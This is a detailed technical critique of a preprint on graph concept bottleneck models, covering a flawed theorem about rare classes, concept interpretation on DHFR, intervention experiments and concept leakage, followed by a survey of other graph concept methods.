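These are the best results in the preprint. GCBM-E beats GRDL by 3.7 and 4.8 points, each more than twice the standard deviation. The figures for GIN and GRDL again match Wang and Fan's exactly, so differences in tuning could explain part of the gap. Niu and colleagues give no results for the count-based GCBM on these datasets, so it is unclear whether the advantage depends on the language model.

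### The theorem about rare classes

Niu and colleagues also offer a proof that GCBMs must have a higher AUC than black-box models whenever one class is rare. The first half is meant to show that a GCBM's prediction scores differ clearly between the two classes. The second half, which is meant to show that a black box's scores hardly differ, contains an error.

Suppose 5% of the molecules are active, and a black box separates the classes well, giving a high score to 90% of the active molecules and 10% of the inactive ones. The share of all molecules with a high score is then 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14. The proof below uses these numbers.

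1. Because active molecules are rare, the share among all molecules is close to the share among inactive ones, so 0.10 ≈ 0.095 + 0.045. The error is 0.04.
2. Subtracting the inactive molecules' part, 0.095, from both sides leaves 0.005 ≈ 0.045. The error is still 0.04, but it is now eight times as large as the left-hand side.
3. Dividing both sides by 0.05, the share of active molecules, gives 0.10 ≈ 0.90.

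According to the proof, the black box gives high scores to active and inactive molecules about equally often. But dividing an approximation with a small error by another small number makes it unreliable, and the rarer the class, the more the division magnifies the error.

These three steps also don't depend on the model being a black box. The same steps would prove that a GCBM's scores hardly differ between the classes either, which contradicts the first half of the argument.

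For most of that first half, Niu and colleagues rely on assumptions that the concepts differ between the classes, that the predicted scores closely match the concept labels, and that the last layer preserves nearly all of that difference. A GCBM that satisfies all three assumptions will separate the classes. The comparison with black boxes depends entirely on the second half, which is faulty.

The preprint's own measurements contradict the theorem's conclusion. If a black box's scores were nearly the same for both classes, its AUC would be close to 50%, but GIN reached 84.6% on PC-3. The proof measures the separation between classes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal variance, so an AUC can be converted into a divergence. On PC-3, GIN's AUC corresponds to a divergence of about 1.04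 and GCBM-E's to about 1.48. According to the theorem, GIN's divergence should be far smaller than GCBM-E's, but it is 70% as large.

No theorem this general could be true, because a GCBM is itself a GNN with particular last layers, so a large enough unrestricted network can compute the same scores. A bottleneck can only help by making a good solution easier to find in training. Niu and colleagues suggest such a mechanism when they argue that the concept labels force the network to learn features that distinguish the classes, whereas an ordinary network would mostly learn features of the common class. This is plausible, and one could test it by adding the concept error to an ordinary GIN's training loss without restricting its last layer, or by giving active molecules more weight in the GIN's loss.

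### Purine and pteridine rings in DHFR

The DHFR dataset is named after dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that several drugs block. Niu and colleagues diagrammed the linear layer's weights, showing only the eight concepts with the largest absolute weights for each class. Four concepts, numbers 20, 42, 47 and 59, stood out for both classes. They traced concepts back to the molecules containing them and identified concept 20 as a purine ring and concept 42 as a pteridine ring. They cite four biochemical studies as confirmation that both rings are key active groups in molecules that block the enzyme.

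The researchers looked at the weights and drawings themselves and compared two concepts with the literature. They call this a human evaluation, but the term usually refers to a study in which other people judge or use the explanations. They report no participants, rating procedure or measure of agreement.

They also didn't compare these concepts with ones that had small weights. DHFR consists largely of similar molecules that chemists made to block the same enzyme, so many subtrees probably lie on or near a double ring. If the lowest-weight concepts also mapped to purine and pteridine rings, the match would reflect the makeup of the dataset rather than how the model weights concepts. A stricter test would be to give chemists a mix of concepts with large and small weights, without telling them which is which, and ask them to pick out the important ones.

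The link to the literature is hard to verify from the citations. The titles of the four studies include quinazoline, pyrimethamine, cycloguanil and biphenyl compounds, but not purine, and "pteridine" appears only in the name of a different enzyme, pteridine reductase. The articles may still discuss both rings, but Niu and colleagues don't cite a specific finding. The pteridine ring is still a reasonable candidate because dihydrofolate, the normal substrate of dihydrofolate reductase, contains one.

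Niu and colleagues also take high weights for both classes as a sign that a concept is critical. This is a problem because only the difference between the two weights affects the prediction, so a concept with a weight of 0.5 for each class would have no influence. In GCBM-E, the pteridine concept's weight of 0.094 for class 1 cancels half of its weight of 0.188 for class 0. The purine concept matters more because its weights, 0.384 and −0.011, are further apart, which is the opposite of the reason the preprint gives.

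The diagram makes such differences difficult to see. Each line's width is the exponential of the weight's absolute value, so even a weight of zero gets a line of width 1. Weights of 0.384 and −0.011 would have lines of width 1.47 and 1.01, although the first weight is 35 times as large in magnitude. Reversing the signs of the weights would not change how the lines look.

Even a perfect match with biochemistry would establish only that the explanation is plausible.

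### Agreement with annotated substructures

Niu and colleagues ran a quantitative test on two datasets of molecules, Solubility and Benzene, in which annotations mark the atoms that should explain each molecule's class. They chose the two concepts with the highest information gain, highlighted every atom that belongs to either, and computed an AUC for how well the highlighted atoms agree with the annotated ones.

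| Method | Solubility | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
| GCBM and GCBM-E | 91.2 | 83.6 |
| ConfExplainer | 80.5 | 75.3 |
| PGExplainer | 77.9 | 48.2 |
| VGIB | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| PGIB | 65.0 | 61.3 |
| ProtGNN | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 51.8 | 54.7 |

GCBM has the highest score on both datasets, but the trained network does not affect this result. Information gain depends only on the graphs and their classes, and highlighting the atoms only requires finding the subtrees in each molecule. This is why GCBM and GCBM-E have identical scores. A GCBM with random weights would also get 91.2 and 83.6, and the same scores could be computed without any network. Niu and colleagues mention as an advantage that no training is needed, which saves computation.

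The experiment shows that subtrees that separate the classes tend to overlap with the annotated atoms, which is a useful check on the selection of concepts. The overlap is less surprising for Benzene, where a molecule's class depends on whether it contains a benzene ring, so subtrees that separate the classes should include parts of that ring.

The comparison with methods such as GNNExplainer is misleading because GNNExplainer is designed to identify what a particular trained network used. If that network relied on a different feature of the molecules, a correct explanation would disagree with the annotation and get a low score. GCBM's highlighting can't be penalized this way because it doesn't describe a network. To test the model's explanations, Niu and colleagues could have highlighted the concepts that contributed most to each prediction (each concept's weight times its score).

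The result also depends on how many concepts they use.

| Concepts | Solubility | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2 | 83.6 |
| 5 | 81.2 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 15 | 68.9 | 84.0 |

On Solubility, GCBM is only 0.7 points ahead of ConfExplainer with five concepts, and it is behind both ConfExplainer and PGExplainer with ten. On Benzene, the number of concepts hardly affects GCBM's score. The preprint's main comparison uses two concepts on both datasets, which is the best number for Solubility and the worst for Benzene. The full model has 64 concepts for each height.

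Using more concepts can lower the score because they may highlight more atoms outside the annotation. If each atom is either highlighted or not, the AUC is the average of the share of annotated atoms that the method highlights and the share of other atoms that it doesn't. Suppose a molecule has 20 atoms, 6 of them annotated. If two concepts cover all 6 and 2 others, the AUC is (1 + 12/14)/2, or 93%. If 15 concepts cover the same 6 and 9 others, the AUC drops to (1 + 5/14)/2, or 68%. Highlighting every atom gives 50%.

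Solubility seems to behave like this example. The concepts beyond the first two still have high information gain, but they mostly add atoms outside the annotation. Those atoms may well help the model predict solubility. If so, an explanation limited to two concepts would match the annotation better but describe the model less completely.

### Editing concept scores

In the intervention experiments, Niu and colleagues changed the models by hand and counted how many predictions on DHFR became correct. For GCBM, they edited the concept scores of misclassified molecules and passed the new scores to the linear layer. This corrected twelve predictions and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%.

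Accuracy could not have gone down in this experiment because the researchers edited only molecules that the model had misclassified, and with two classes, any change to a wrong prediction corrects it. Someone with a new molecule wouldn't know whether its prediction needs editing.

Correcting 12 molecules raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which implies a total of about 750 molecules, roughly the whole dataset. GCBM therefore misclassified about 107 molecules, and around 95 stayed wrong after the edit. If Niu and colleagues replaced the predicted scores with the correct concept labels, as Koh and colleagues did with x-rays, then inaccurate scores account for only about one error in nine. The rest would come from the linear layer or from concepts that aren't enough to determine the class. The preprint doesn't discuss this.

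### Editing the weights

For GCBM-E, Niu and colleagues changed the weights of the purine and pteridine concepts. They began by selecting molecules of class 1 that the model had put in class 0, keeping only those whose predicted concept scores were similar to the concept labels, with a cosine of at least 0.6. For these molecules they calculated the average lead of the wrong class and the average score of the concept. The size of the edit was then

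change in weight = (average lead of the wrong class + 0.2) / (2 × average concept score).

They added this amount to the concept's weight for class 1 and subtracted it from the weight for class 0. For example, if the wrong class leads by 0.3 on average and the average concept score is 0.5, each weight changes by 0.5. For a molecule with the average concept score, the class 1 score then rises by 0.25 and the class 0 score falls by 0.25, so the right class leads by 0.2.

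Unlike an edited score, an edited weight affects every molecule, so it can also cause new errors.

| Edit | Corrected | New errors | Net gain | Accuracy after (before: 86.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purine concept only | 11 | 6 | 5 | 86.8% |
| Pteridine concept only | 8 | 5 | 3 | 86.5% |
| Sum of the separate edits | 19 | 11 | 8 | |
| Both concepts together | 15 | 8 | 7 | 87.0% |

The joint edit did better than either edit alone but slightly worse than the two added together. It corrected 15 molecules, compared with 19 for the separate edits combined, and its net gain was 7, compared with 8. Niu and colleagues incorrectly write that the joint edit corrected more molecules than the sum of the separate edits. They see this as validation of combinatorial reasoning, because it would mean that the concepts work in synergy.

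The two separate edits must have corrected some of the same molecules. As long as the concept scores aren't negative, both edits push every molecule towards class 1, so the joint edit corrects every molecule that either one corrects alone. The joint edit corrected 15 molecules, so at least 4 of the 19 corrections from the separate edits were duplicates.

A total above 19 wouldn't have demonstrated synergy either. In a linear layer, the joint edit changes each molecule's class totals by the sum of the separate changes. If the wrong class leads by 0.5 and each edit reduces the lead by 0.3, neither edit alone corrects the prediction, but the two together do, even though the concepts don't interact. The joint edit is also larger than either separate edit, because it applies both in full, and each is already large enough to reverse the average lead.

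### Did the edits improve the model?

The gains in accuracy are weak evidence because Niu and colleagues used the same molecules to design the edits and to test them. They calculated each weight change from misclassified molecules and their true classes, then checked on the entire test set that corrections outnumbered new errors. A fair test would derive the edit from one set of molecules and measure accuracy on another.

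The gains are also small. If each changed prediction were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least as good as 15 corrections to 8 new errors would occur about one time in ten.

It is unclear which model the researchers edited. Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten models with different weights, but the preprint lists only one pair of weights for each concept. The accuracy figures seem to cover nearly all of DHFR, and any one of the ten models would have been trained on nine tenths of that dataset.

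The experiment also lacks a comparison with other edits. All the selected molecules belonged to class 1 but were misclassified as class 0, so any edit that favours class 1 would correct some of them and misclassify some molecules of class 0. Raising the constant term for class 1 would do this without changing any concept. If that edit, or the same change to a randomly chosen concept, also gave a net gain of about 7, the purine and pteridine concepts would have no special role in the result.

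The new weights are hard to reconcile with the chemical interpretation. Before the edits, both concepts counted in favour of class 0, purine by 0.395 per unit of score and pteridine by 0.094. Afterwards, both counted in favour of class 1, purine by 0.447 and pteridine by 0.775. If the model had relied on these two rings and learned their effect correctly, reversing both should have caused many errors. Only 23 of about 750 predictions switched between correct and incorrect, and accuracy rose slightly.

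One possible reason is that the two scores are close to zero for most molecules. Another is that other concepts describe the same ring systems, and their unchanged weights still supply most of the evidence for class 0. Niu and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the distribution of the two scores and the correlations between all the concepts.

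## Do the concept scores carry information that their names do not state?

The concept scores probably do carry information that their names do not state, but nobody has measured how much. Niu and colleagues report no test for this concept leakage, and GCBM combines joint training, continuous scores, a linear last layer and many concepts, all of which increase leakage in image models. If GCBM's scores leak, the weight of 0.384 on "purine ring" applies to a number that reflects information besides the purine ring.

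### How decimals can encode the class

A continuous score can take many more values than the two that a yes-or-no concept needs. In an invented example, substructures A and B always occur together and appear in half of the graphs of each class, so knowing whether a graph contains them does not help predict its class.

| Graph | A and B present | Class | Score for A | Score for B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
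| 1 | yes | 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, so concept accuracy is 100%. A linear layer with weights of 1 and −1 classifies all four graphs correctly from the unrounded scores. If we round the scores first, the difference between the two scores is zero in every row, so the layer gives every graph the same output and cannot separate the classes.

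The weights also give the misleading impression that A counts in favour of class 1 and B against it, although neither ever occurs without the other. The problem is hard to detect from the concept error, because the mean squared error is only 0.0125, a twentieth of what a model would get by always predicting 0.5.

### The first demonstrations

In 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray models by giving each model only one of the ten concepts. The table shows the root mean square error of the predicted grade, with the middle column averaged over the ten one-concept models.

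| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Predictor that receives the true concepts | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models performed almost as well with one concept as with all ten. With one concept, they also did far better than a predictor given that concept's true value, so their single score must have carried other information about the grade.

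In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They first trained the concept network without the odd-even labels, then trained a second network on its scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, although the true concept values would have allowed only 50%.

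The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. Even among images that are not fours, the score varies with their shape, and the second network learned to use this variation.

The obvious remedy is to round the scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the class. The models classified accurately with continuous scores, but rounding the scores reduced their accuracy to about 50%, as it should. The same year, Havasi and colleagues gave models with rounded scores a side channel that passes extra information around the concepts. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel raised accuracy but made the models less interpretable and less responsive to intervention.

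### How to measure leakage

The simplest measure of leakage comes from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which defines it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. A model that predicts its concepts badly can leak without exceeding that predictor's accuracy.

Other measures use mutual information, the quantity by which Niu and colleagues rank their subtrees. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) asks how much the continuous scores reveal about the class to someone who already knows the yes-or-no concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores:

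- Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the mutual information between a concept's score and the class, minus the mutual information between its true label and the class. Dividing by the entropy of the class gives a value of at most 1, and negative values count as 0.
- Interconcept leakage (ICL) is the corresponding difference for pairs of concepts. It measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true labels do.

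In the example with A and B, CTL is 1, because each score alone identifies the class while the labels give no information about it. ICL is 0, because the labels of A and B already determine each other.

Parisini and colleagues showed why concept accuracy can't replace such measures. They trained two models on images of coloured shapes, and both predicted essentially all concepts and classes correctly. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concept values, the first model's accuracy didn't drop, but the second's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a classifier trained on the true values. The second model's last layer depended on information in the scores that the true values don't contain.

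Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. The older measure was also high for models with rounded concept scores and independent training, which can't leak in this sense.

A low CTL doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four image models, each trained once.

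| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM has almost no leakage. It predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concept scores don't need to carry extra information about the class.

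Estimating mutual information also requires data. The smallest dataset that Parisini and colleagues used has 6,498 images. MUTAG has 188 graphs, so estimates for its 256 concepts would be much less certain. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated leakage with trained classifiers and found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the result is.

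### Which training modes leak most?

Joint training causes the most leakage, because the network can directly reduce its classification error by putting useful information into the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues jointly trained a model to predict a class that depends on three independent concepts, but gave it only two of them. It reached an AUC of 0.999, while a network that received the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. Each of the two scores also helped to predict the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

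Sequential training does not reward the concept network in this way, but leakage can still occur because the last layer learns from continuous scores and can use any information in their exact values. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Parisini and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues, describe sequential leakage as similar to joint leakage, but the one-concept knee models leaked far less with sequential training. The digits were an extreme case in which the true concepts carried no information, so any accuracy above 50% was due to leakage.

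Independent training causes the least leakage. The last layer is trained only on true concept values, so it can't learn to use extra information hidden in the scores. If the model also rounds its scores at test time, Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible by definition.

They found several other causes of leakage:

- **A low weight on the concept error.** Raising the weight λ reduced leakage, but never to zero in models with continuous scores. Above about 10, some models failed to learn the task or leaked more again.
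- **Missing concepts.** When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A linear last layer.** When the class depended on the concepts in a way that a linear layer can't express, leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons.
- **Scores with too much freedom.** Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities when the concepts were yes-or-no.

GCBM's last layer is linear, so a rule such as "exactly one of A and B" would give its GIN a reason to leak.

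GCBM's scores are a less clear case. Niu and colleagues mention no function that limits the scores' range, but the concept labels are also continuous, and Parisini and colleagues consider unbounded scores suitable for continuous concepts. However, people read these labels as yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a purine ring".

### A bottleneck as wide as the network

GCBM has 256 concepts (64 at each of four levels), the same as the number of hidden units in its GIN. The concept layer is therefore no narrower than the network's representation of the graph, and only the concept error and the sparsity penalty restrict what passes through it.

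The layer is also wide compared with the data. In ten-fold cross-validation on MUTAG, each model trains on about 169 graphs. If the score vectors of these graphs are linearly independent, a linear layer with 256 inputs can fit any assignment of classes to them, including a random one. High training accuracy would then not show whether the concepts matter.

A wide layer also makes leakage easier. Suppose every concept has a weight of 0.2 or −0.2 for a class. Raising that class's total by 0.2 then requires shifts in the scores that add up to 1, after adjusting for the signs of the weights, and the network can spread these shifts evenly across the concepts.

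| Number of scores | Shift in each score | Sum of squared concept errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With 256 scores, the class total changes as much as with one score, but the concept error is 256 times smaller. Someone inspecting any single score would see a deviation of 0.004 and consider the score accurate.

The sparsity penalty works against this, but its effect depends on how many nonzero weights remain, which Niu and colleagues don't report.

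GCBM-E became less accurate when the concept error had a lower weight. This is some evidence against heavy leakage, since a model that relied mainly on leaked information should do better under less pressure to predict the concepts accurately. Parisini and colleagues found that accuracy fell at high weights in their experiments with missing concepts. But predicting substructures may also help a GNN learn from small datasets, whether or not the last layer uses the scores as their names suggest.

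### Random concepts work almost as well

The table gives the percent accuracy of GCBM-E with its selected concepts, GCBM-E with randomly chosen concepts, and the plain GIN in the same preprint.

| Dataset | Selected concepts | Random concepts | Plain GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 93.6 ± 4.0 | 92.5 ± 4.3 | 89.4 ± 5.6 |
| COX2 | 85.9 ± 3.2 | 85.0 ± 2.5 | 81.6 ± 4.9 |
| DHFR | 86.1 ± 3.2 | 85.7 ± 3.3 | 82.6 ± 2.6 |
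| IMDB-M | 53.1 ± 2.4 | 53.0 ± 3.3 | 50.9 ± 1.7 |

The version with random concepts keeps about three quarters of GCBM-E's lead over GIN on MUTAG and nearly all of it on IMDB-M. Niu and colleagues attribute the drop to the low information gain of many random concepts, which gives graphs of different classes similar scores and makes them hard to separate in the last layer. That would explain a large drop better than the small one on these datasets.

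One possible explanation is that random substructures are informative too. A molecule's subtrees overlap heavily, so 256 random ones may describe most of its important features. If a level has few distinct subtrees, a random choice of 64 will also include many of the selected ones. The other possibility is that the layer passes on information about the class regardless of what its concepts are called.

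Mahinpei and colleagues ran an experiment that separates these two effects. They drew random planes through the space of digit images and used which side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. The task was again to tell odd from even digits, this time with only 0, 1, 6 and 7. They trained one network on the true yes-or-no values of the random concepts and another on the continuous scores of a sequentially trained concept network.

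| Random concepts | Accuracy from true values | Accuracy from continuous scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Both effects are present. With 100 concepts, the true values raise accuracy 28 points above chance, and the continuous scores add another 14. Accuracy with the true values barely rises between 50 and 100 concepts, while accuracy with the continuous scores keeps improving. Niu and colleagues report no equivalent of the middle column, so their experiment can't show how much each effect contributes.

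Each label in GCBM-E is the cosine between the graph's vector and a concept vector, both of which have only 64 numbers. The 64 labels at one height therefore normally determine the direction of the graph's vector completely, whichever subtrees the concept vectors come from.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the graph's vector points along (0.6, 0.8). With concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the labels are 0.6 and 0.8. If we replace the second concept vector with (0.8, 0.6), the labels become 0.6 and 0.96. We can still recover the graph's second coordinate from the new labels, since (0.96 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.8.

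The exact labels of 64 random concepts therefore contain the same information as those of 64 selected ones, unless some concept vectors are weighted sums of others. A linear layer can also express the same rules with either set. We would expect random concepts to work almost as well as selected ones in GCBM-E, as they do, so this result provides little evidence about whether the network adds information to the labels that the concept names do not state.

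It does reveal a problem in the labels, which together describe the graph's whole vector rather than 64 separate substructures. CTL would not detect this problem because it compares scores with those labels. For GCBM-E, the scores should instead be compared with the presence or absence of each subtree. A random-concept test would be more informative on the count-based GCBM, whose labels do depend on the counts of the named subtrees.

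### Controls that would settle the question

The easiest control, which requires no new training, would be to replace all of GCBM's scores with the exact concept labels for every test graph and measure accuracy again. Niu and colleagues made edits only to misclassified molecules, so those edits couldn't reveal a loss of accuracy. According to Parisini and colleagues, poor accuracy after such a replacement always indicates leakage, but good accuracy doesn't rule it out.

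A linear classifier trained on the true concept labels would show how well the named concepts alone predict the class. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more detailed test. It sorts the concepts by how strongly they correlate with the class, weakest first, and trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few and another on their predicted scores. If the scores of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the class better than their true values do, the scores are leaking information about the class.

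The closest existing figure for graphs is the accuracy of the WL kernel, which compares graphs directly by their subtree counts. Niu and colleagues report that it reaches 87.4% on MUTAG and 82.4% on DHFR, compared with 93.5% and 85.7% for GCBM. These gaps could reflect leakage, but the kernel uses all subtrees instead of the selected ones, and it ran with default settings, while GCBM's settings were tuned. A linear classifier may also do worse only because the correct rule isn't linear. Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend training several classifiers on the true concepts, from a linear one to more flexible ones.

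Hard thresholds would remove the decimals from the concept scores, but in GCBM no single cut-off reliably separates rare subtrees from absent ones. Training the network to predict presence or absence would be simpler. Even then, 256 yes-or-no values can encode a lot about a graph, as the 78% accuracy from random true values in the digit experiment shows.

**Fewer effective concepts** would limit the bottleneck's width. In VLG-CBM, a 2024 image bottleneck that Niu and colleagues cite, the number of effective concepts is the average number of nonzero weights per class. Plotting accuracy against this number, for selected and for random concepts, would show whether the choice of concepts matters when only five or ten can contribute. The one-concept knee models show that a single jointly trained score can contain most of the information needed for the answer, so this control is convincing only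 when combined with a different training mode.

With sequential training, the prediction loss would no longer push the GIN to leak extra information into the concept scores. Independent training is stricter and just as easy, since the exact concept labels are available for every training graph. If accuracy on MUTAG stayed near 93.6% in either mode, leakage from joint training could not be the main reason for GCBM-E's performance.

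A further test would be to shuffle the concept labels among the training graphs, so that each graph is labeled with the substructures of another. The concept names would then be meaningless. If joint training still produced about the same test accuracy, the layer would be passing on class information regardless of its labels.

### Remedies and what they cost

Rounded scores and independent training are the easiest remedies to understand, but they reduce accuracy when the concepts don't fully determine the class. Parisini and colleagues kept only 22 of the 112 concepts in the bird dataset. A classifier given the true values of those 22 identified 83.6% of the birds correctly, compared with essentially 100% when given all 112. A model that uses no information beyond the values of those 22 concepts is unlikely to do much better.

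A side channel gives the missing information a separate route to the prediction, so there is less need for the concept scores to carry it. But part of every decision then depends on information that no named concept describes, and the model may come to rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts. The scores may also still carry the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to their joint model for the missing third concept, but the unit didn't reliably learn that concept, and the two named scores still carried information about it.

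Concept embedding models replace each score with a vector. For every concept, the network predicts one vector for "present", one for "absent" and a probability that the concept is present. The last layer receives the average of the two vectors, weighted by that probability. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks, but Parisini and colleagues report that the models' accuracy on birds stays nearly the same when up to 90% of the concepts are missing. The vectors evidently contain much of the information needed to predict the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also argues that such models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks.

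If GCBM used a vector of 16 numbers for each concept, its linear layer would have 4,096 inputs instead of 256, and each concept would have 16 weights per class instead of one.

Training an embedding model with interventions can hide the problem. Parisini and colleagues found that, on two of five datasets, the vector matching a concept's true value carried more information about the class than the other vector did. Correcting a concept then improves the prediction partly because it selects the more informative vector, so good results under intervention are weak evidence that the model uses its concepts as named.

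Researchers disagree about whether all leakage is bad. Parisini and colleagues advise that a task isn't suited to a concept-based model if the available concepts are insufficient. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that incomplete concepts are normal in practice, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds correctly to interventions, and proposes training models to predict well when all their concepts are set to their true values.

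He also argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining the model with explaining the task. A linear layer on rounded scores fully explains how the model gets from concepts to a class, even if the concepts omit something that matters for the task.

Niu and colleagues interpret the weights as the rule by which a GNN combines substructures. Leakage puts part of that rule in the scores, where the weights don't show it, even if every intervention works. Benign leakage may still be acceptable to a chemist whose aim is accurate predictions and the ability to correct them.

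## What else can serve as concepts for a graph bottleneck?

Researchers have built graph bottlenecks from at least four other kinds of concept: clusters that the network forms during training, phrases from a language model, computed chemical properties, and entries in a standard list of molecular fragments. They differ mainly in whether anyone can check a concept's value. A short program can compute the correct value for the hand-chosen concepts of Georgiev and colleagues and the subtree counts of Niu and colleagues, but a cluster has no correct value because only the network's behaviour defines it.

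### Clusters of node vectors

GNNs tend to give similar vectors to nodes with similar surroundings. GCExplainer, a post hoc method from 2021, groups the node vectors of a trained network into clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, moved the clustering into the network, so that training shapes the clusters and the prediction depends on them. They call the new layer the concept encoder module. (Its abbreviation, CEM, is also that of the unrelated concept embedding model.)

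The last message-passing layer gives each node a vector of m numbers, which the module converts in three steps:

1. A softmax function turns the numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.
2. The module divides the shares by the largest share.
3. Every result of at least 0.5 becomes 1, and every other result becomes 0.

Nodes with the same code of ones and zeros belong to the same concept. The rounding only groups the nodes, since the classifier receives the unrounded values.

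In the paper's example, one node has the vector (−1.2, 2.3) and another has (2.2, 1.8). Their shares are (0.03, 0.97) and (0.60, 0.40), and the paper gives their codes as (0, 1) and (1, 0). This example skips the division in step 2. If each node's shares are divided by that node's largest share, the second node's shares become (1, 0.67) and its code changes to (1, 1). The division makes up to 2^m concepts possible. Without it, m units would give only about m + 1 codes, because a node's shares add up to 1 and two of them can't both exceed 0.5.

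BA-Shapes, one of the test datasets, is a random graph with 80 five-node "houses" attached, 700 nodes in all. The network for it has 10 units, so it can produce up to 1,024 concept codes, more than the graph has nodes.

The classifier is a logic explained network, which relies mainly on a few units and yields a Boolean formula for each class. For example, a node is in the middle of a house if it is "a middle node on the near side of the attaching edge" OR "a middle node on the far side". To classify a whole graph, the network first averages the values of all the graph's nodes. *SHARCS* (2023) notes that averaging can give different graphs the same concepts. A graph whose nodes have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average, (0.5, 0.5), as one whose nodes have (1, 1) and (0, 0). *SHARCS* sums the node concepts instead, so the graph's scores depend on how often each concept occurs.

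Magister and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy compared with an ordinary GNN, and a gain of about 8 percentage points on one synthetic dataset. Correcting concepts by hand raised accuracy to more than 98% on most of the synthetic datasets, and by up to 10 points on two real ones with fewer than ten interventions. To make such a correction, a person must first interpret the clusters from a set of drawings, so the "right" code depends on that person's interpretation. For example, if most nodes with the code (0, 1) belong to grids, and the person sees that a misclassified node with this code belongs to a circle, they can change its values to (1, 1), the code of most circle nodes.

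The paper also measures purity, or how similar the surroundings of nodes in the same cluster are. The scores are close to perfect, but they cover only the best concept in each network, are based on just three examples of it, and exclude surroundings of more than 10 to 13 nodes.

Magister and colleagues name two main limitations. Each node can have only one concept, and the drawings show everything within a few steps of a node, including parts that have nothing to do with the concept. Showing only the largest structure that all the examples share would be better, but finding it would take far too much computation. They also acknowledge that the method often produces many concepts. On the real datasets, they tried smaller codes because the network kept forming very small clusters.

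### Message passing between concepts

A concept layer after the last round of message passing can't show how a concept came about. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, therefore compute concepts in every round. Each node has a raw vector u and a concept vector q, and the layer mixes them using the same weight matrix W for both:

h = (1 − η) × uW + η × qW.

The node sends h to its neighbours. The weight of each message is also a mixture:

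weight = (1 − γ) × structural weight + γ × attention weight.

The structural weight between two nodes with d₁ and d₂ connections is 1/√(d₁d₂). The attention weight depends on the two nodes' concept vectors, and a node's attention weights add up to 1. Each node sums the weighted messages, adds a learned constant, and applies the softmax and division from the earlier module to get its next concept vector. The network learns η and γ during training, and a penalty pulls both towards 0.8 so that the network uses its concepts.

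In this design u bypasses the concepts. A second version, the pure convolution, drops u and passes on only concept vectors, so only it works as a bottleneck. Despite the penalty, η ended up below 0.5 on four of the five node classification datasets, meaning that the mixed network relied more on its raw vectors than on its concepts there.

Magister and Liò tested both versions on eleven datasets, with five training runs each. The table gives the accuracy on six of them, in percent.

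| Dataset | Mixed | Pure | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 |
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| Tree-Cycle | 97.7 | 97.0 | 84.6 |
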